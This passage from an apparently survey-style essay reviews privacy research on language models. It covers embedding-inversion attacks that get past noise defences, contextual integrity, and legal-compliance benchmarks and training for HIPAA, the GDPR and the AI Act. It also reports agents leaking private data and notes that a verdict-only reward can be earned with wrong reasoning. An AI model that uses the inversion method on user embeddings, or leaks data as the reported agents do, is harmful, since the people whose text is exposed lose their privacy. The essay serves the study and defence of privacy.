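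In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) got around this by training a network to remove some of the noise before inversion. On one embedding model, vec2text scored an F1 of 87% without noise and 50% with it. Retraining vec2text on noisy embeddings raised this to 58%, and adding the denoising network raised it to 77%. Doubling the noise lowered the score only to 72%. The attacker never needs a clean embedding but must know the type and strength of the defender's noise. Wang and colleagues calculate that ten queries with the same text are enough to estimate the strength to within about 1%. They tested only texts of up to 32 tokens, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on longer documents.

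Another proposal in the literature is to multiply all embeddings by a secret number. This seems weak on its own because it changes each vector's length but not its direction. If the embedding model always produces vectors of length one, as many do, an attacker can undo the change by rescaling. *Eguard* (2024) returns to the idea behind the group's 2022 defence and reduces the mutual information between embedding and text.

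Elaasar and Lopes recommend that access controls and retention rules for embeddings suit the text the embeddings came from. Under such rules, a company that has promised to delete a customer's messages would also have to delete the embeddings of those messages.

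## Privacy as appropriate information flow, and the turn to legal compliance

Song's group judged its early attacks by whether they recovered private text. But people share private information every day without losing privacy, for example when they describe their symptoms to a doctor. Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of ethics and technology, explained why in 2004 with a theory called contextual integrity. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) summarises the theory as saying that privacy depends on whether information about people flows according to the norms of the setting it comes from, not only on secrecy or personal control over the information.

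A flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition attached to the flow, such as consent, confidentiality or a particular purpose. The table compares two flows of the same medical record.

| Parameter | To the treating doctor | To the employer |
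|---|---|---|
| Sender | Hospital | Hospital |
| Recipient | Doctor treating the patient | Patient's employer |
| Subject | Patient | Patient |
| Type of information | Diagnosis and medication | Diagnosis and medication |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | Without the patient's consent |

Most people would accept a hospital sending a patient's record to a doctor but object to it sending the same record to the patient's employer. A filter that detects personal information can't distinguish the two flows, because it examines only the record, which is identical in both. It must either block the record from the doctor or let the employer read it. A more accurate detector would have the same problem, since the relevant difference lies outside the text. A list of approved recipients isn't enough either. If the patient asks the hospital to send the record to the employer to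 support a claim for sick leave, the flow becomes acceptable, although only the transmission principle has changed.

The theory also covers public information. Bing's chatbot gathered staff email addresses that were already public on university pages. Lecturers publish those addresses so that students and colleagues can write to them, and adding them to a spammer's mailing list would serve a different purpose.

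### Treating laws as norms

The titles of Song's talks reflect the group's shift in emphasis from privacy attacks to legal compliance. In 2023 he spoke on "Privacy Attacks on Large Language Models". Later titles were "AI Privacy & Safety Compliance: From Checklist to Reasoning" (2024), "Towards Compliant LLM Agents" (2025) and "Trustworthy AI through the Lens of Compliance" (2026). The group's benchmarks shifted too. PrivLM-Bench measured what attackers could recover, while the later ones measure whether a model's judgment of a disclosure agrees with the law.

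Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) connected the theory to the law in *GoldCoin* by treating each clause of HIPAA, the American law on health information, as a norm. A permitting clause allows a flow whose parameters meet its conditions, and a forbidding clause rules out a flow that fits its description. This gives researchers written answers to check a model against. In *PrivaCI-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) say that court cases are especially useful because they are rich in context and have "clean labels with professional judgments".

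Ganesh and colleagues call contextual integrity a social theory of privacy, but a test of legal compliance can miss social norms that no law contains. Suppose a friend, rather than the hospital, tells the employer about the patient's diagnosis. HIPAA mainly binds health insurers, healthcare providers and the firms that process their data, so a model that knows the law should answer "not applicable". That answer is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the friend betrayed a confidence.

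Even where a law applies, it may be too general to determine whether a particular flow of information is appropriate. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, point out that HIPAA may limit who can see clinical records without specifying which nurse may open a particular patient's file. *Beyond Disclosure* raises a similar problem with AI systems that remember past conversations. A chatbot may lawfully store health details that a user shared for medical advice, then bring them up in a setting with different norms. Privacy law restricts the purposes for which a company may use data, but *Beyond Disclosure* argues that "purpose" covers only part of what the five parameters do.

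The group's papers do not reply directly to this objection. *PrivaCI-Bench* cites a 2025 position paper, *Contextual integrity washing for language models*, but only as a survey that proposes four tenets of the theory. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) come closest to a reply in *Privacy Checklist*, where they describe their results on HIPAA as preliminary and hope that future research will also cover social norms. Song's web page now lists laws, company rules and social norms separately as things that AI agents should comply with, so he evidently doesn't think that the law covers everything.

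The group could also argue that only the law provides reliable answers to train on, since people disagree about norms. But another team has trained models on norms directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that substantially reduced inappropriate disclosures using only about 700 synthetic examples with varied disclosure norms. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate test with human annotations. Training on norms is therefore feasible, but it is unclear whose norms the automatically generated examples represent, while a statute at least has public authority.

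### Learning HIPAA from invented cases

Few court cases about HIPAA are publicly available, so Fan and colleagues had GPT-4 invent some for training. They divided the law's privacy rule into its smallest clauses and picked out 269 that permit a disclosure and 40 that forbid one. GPT-4 wrote several stories for each clause and labelled their parameters, such as the recipient. Automatic checks removed stories that lacked a parameter or no longer matched their clause. The researchers kept one story per clause, 309 in all, and added 309 real cases to which HIPAA didn't apply.

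They used these cases to train four small open models. When judging a disclosure, each model learned to list the parameters, cite the relevant clause and then give a verdict. The test consisted of 214 real court cases, half of them about HIPAA. The models became very good at recognising whether HIPAA applied. Llama2-13B, for example, improved from 91.1% to 99.5%. Deciding whether a disclosure complied with the law was harder, as the results for the 107 HIPAA cases show:

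| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 46.7% | 69.2% | 40.8% | 58.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 56.1% | 79.4% | 47.1% | 59.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.5% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 67.0% |
| Llama2-13B | 65.4% | 76.6% | 56.7% | 64.8% |
| Always answering "permitted" | 81.3% | – | 44.8% | – |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from 87 of the 107 disclosures being lawful. A program that always answered "permitted" would have been more accurate than any of the trained models. Macro-F1 is a better measure because it gives permitted and forbidden cases equal weight, and it shows that the training helped. The scores are imprecise, though, because the test had only 20 forbidden cases.

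The theory itself seems to have contributed to the improvement. Llama2-13B cited the right clause in 53% of cases when it listed the parameters first and in 44% when it didn't. But it gave 82 correct verdicts and cited the right clause only 57 times, so at least 25 correct verdicts came with the wrong clause.

In *Privacy Checklist*, Li and colleagues gave models the text of relevant HIPAA clauses instead of training them. The models averaged about 80% accuracy on the real cases when given the clauses, compared with 74% when they only planned their own reasoning steps. They were poor at recognising prohibited disclosures, often because they assumed facts that the case didn't mention. Li and colleagues concluded that current LLMs were "not ready yet to be legal agents".

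### A benchmark for several laws

PrivaCI-Bench extends the testing to about 6,400 cases. It reuses the HIPAA cases and adds three other sets:

- For the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, Li and colleagues collected 2,462 real cases of prohibited conduct. The 675 permitted cases consist of company privacy policies and synthetic examples.
- For the EU AI Act, which was too new to have any cases, they took an online questionnaire that tells companies whether they comply and worked through its possible combinations of answers. GPT-4o turned 3,000 of these combinations into stories.
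- They also included 69 American cases on privacy and technology from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which involve many different laws.

The table shows accuracy when a model received only the case description and a request for a verdict. The last row, again calculated from the make-up of the data, gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer.

| Model | HIPAA | GDPR | AI Act | ACLU |
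|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 72.3% | 49.8% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 85.3% | 61.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8% | 92.0% | 73.8% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.3% | 90.7% | 72.9% | 65.2% |
| Most common answer | 50% | 78% | 34% | 84% |

The high GDPR scores are less impressive than they look. Nearly four-fifths of the cases are prohibited, and the permitted ones come largely from privacy policies, so a model could do well just by recognising that kind of text. The "permitted" labels are also doubtful. Li and colleagues assume that large companies write their policies to comply with the law, but one of their two collections dates from 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect. On the ACLU cases, every model did worse than a program that always answered "prohibited".

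The models were better at describing a flow than at judging it. Li and colleagues made 147,840 multiple-choice questions about each flow's parameters, such as the recipient. Models answered about 90% of the easy questions correctly and 60% of the hard ones, in which the wrong options closely resembled the right one. Supplying the correct parameters improved the models' legal verdicts, and adding the text of the applicable law improved them further.

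When a search program chose the legal clauses, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the GDPR fell from 85.3% to 76.6%, apparently because irrelevant clauses misled it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also produced some large drops, including one from 90.7% to 47.9% for DeepSeek-R1 on the GDPR. That result may be a poor measure of the model's legal reasoning, because the researchers cut off replies at 512 tokens and marked any reply without a readable verdict as wrong, which penalises a model that reasons at length.

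### Rewarding correct verdicts

In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) used the HIPAA, GDPR and AI Act cases to train a model, keeping a fifth of them for testing. They started with OpenThinker-7B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on worked problems in science and mathematics. They then had DeepSeek-R1 write out reasoning on legal cases, checked the verdicts, and trained OpenThinker on 5,080 of these answers.

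The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. The table shows average accuracy on verdicts and on multiple-choice questions about the parameters.

| Stage | Legal verdicts | Questions about parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| After general reasoning training (OpenThinker-7B) | 79.7% | 60.7% |
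| After training on worked legal cases | 87.4% | 71.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.3% | 75.3% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 17.64 percentage points, measured from the first row to the last. About nine of those points came from OpenThinker's existing training and nearly eight from the worked cases. Reinforcement learning added less than one point, or about four more correct verdicts among some 1,270 test cases. It had a larger effect on the questions about parameters. The final model was slightly more accurate than DeepSeek-R1, which is roughly a hundred times its size and scored 86.5%.

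The reward depends only on the verdict, so a model can earn it while misreading the facts or citing the wrong article. GoldCoin's results suggest that this happens often. The doubtful GDPR labels are also a problem because they determine which answers earn the reward.

### From verdicts to the conduct of agents

A model that judges disclosures correctly may still make improper ones. *IDP-Bench* (2026) reports that PrivacyLens found models often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering questions about it, and that leading models leaked private information in more than 25% of interactions. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had one language model hold private information while another tried to obtain it in conversation. The holders shared it with people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with people who were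 not entitled to it.

In *MCIP*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the five parameters to agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to software and data. They represented each step of an agent's work as a flow of information and trained a guard model to recognise ten kinds of risk, such as a request sent to the wrong tool. Training raised the model's accuracy from 57% to 76% at distinguishing safe from unsafe interactions, and from 13% to 54% at identifying the exact category.

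### When the facts are missing

The legal tests rely on a short description containing everything needed for a verdict. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), with Song as last author, gives an example of why it may not. If someone agrees to ChatGPT's terms of use, most models would consider the consent valid, but if that person is a child under 13 living in the EU, the GDPR requires a parent or guardian to consent instead.

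ContextLens splits the work between a model and fixed rules. For the GDPR, the model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each relevant article in turn. The rules then combine the answers in order of priority, starting with whether the law applies at all, then special conditions (such as those for children), ordinary provisions and general principles. For the AI Act, the model answers the online questionnaire, and a program derives a verdict from the answers.

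ContextLens raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the AI Act from 71.2% to 88.1% but left its GDPR score almost unchanged, at 91.9% compared with 92.2%. The AI Act result is weak evidence of better legal judgement, because ContextLens works through the same questionnaire that produced the test cases and their correct answers. On the GDPR, where many of the cases are real, models designed for long reasoning did worse with ContextLens. GPT-5 fell from 87.6% to 81.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 92.0% to 83.1%.

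The more useful finding is that the case descriptions often leave out facts the models need. The three models that Li and colleagues examined answered "not sure" or "none of the above" at least once in 98% to 100% of cases, averaging about five or more unknowns per case. This is unsurprising, since the GDPR cases average about 58 words and the method checks 32 points of law. Many of the benchmark's "correct" verdicts therefore rest on facts that the description doesn't give.

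One example is a notice that Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and informed its users, which the benchmark labels "permitted". Gemini found no evidence of consent or any other lawful basis, so the rules returned "prohibited" and the method was marked wrong. Li and colleagues reviewed the case and concluded that Gemini's verdict might be right.

### Leaving the decision to a fixed rule

In ContextLens the model still decides whether each article permits the conduct. Thornton and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't decide who receives a document. In their design, a separate program controls which of an organisation's files its AI assistant receives. Each file has a label that gives its sensitivity and the roles that may read it, and a separate list records which patients or employees each member of staff deals with. The program releases a file only if the user's role and relationship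 to the person concerned both match, so the assistant can't leak a file that the program withholds. In the example of the medical record, the treating doctor would receive it and a manager in the personnel department would not, however the manager worded the request.

The program followed its policy without error on 2,520 combinations of people and documents from an invented clinic. This is expected of a fixed rule and doesn't show that the policy was good. Writing the labels is the difficult part. When Thornton and colleagues had language models do this, the models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents but reproduced the list of permitted readers for as few as 23%. The low figure partly reflects the task, because documents don't usually state who may read them, and the "right" answer was the researchers' own policy. The models were also inconsistent, which is harder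 to attribute to the task. Labelling the same documents five times with the same instructions changed between 13 and 124 access decisions.

Thornton and colleagues also tested models on the HIPAA court cases from the group's own benchmark. The best set-up was right 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. Permitting prohibited disclosures is the worst kind of error for a privacy safeguard, and high overall accuracy can hide it. Twenty cases is a small sample, but *Privacy Checklist* found the same weakness with older models two years earlier.

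The case for a fixed rule is strong for medical or personnel files, because the organisation knows its staff, it can label documents in advance, and someone is accountable for the policy. But a label covers a whole file, so a billing clerk who needs one code from a record must get either the whole record or nothing. Thornton and colleagues also set aside what the assistant does with text it has already received. And a fixed rule can't judge a message that a user has just typed, because nobody has labelled it. A model would have to interpret it, though the model could answer "not sure", as ContextLens does, and leave the decision to a person.
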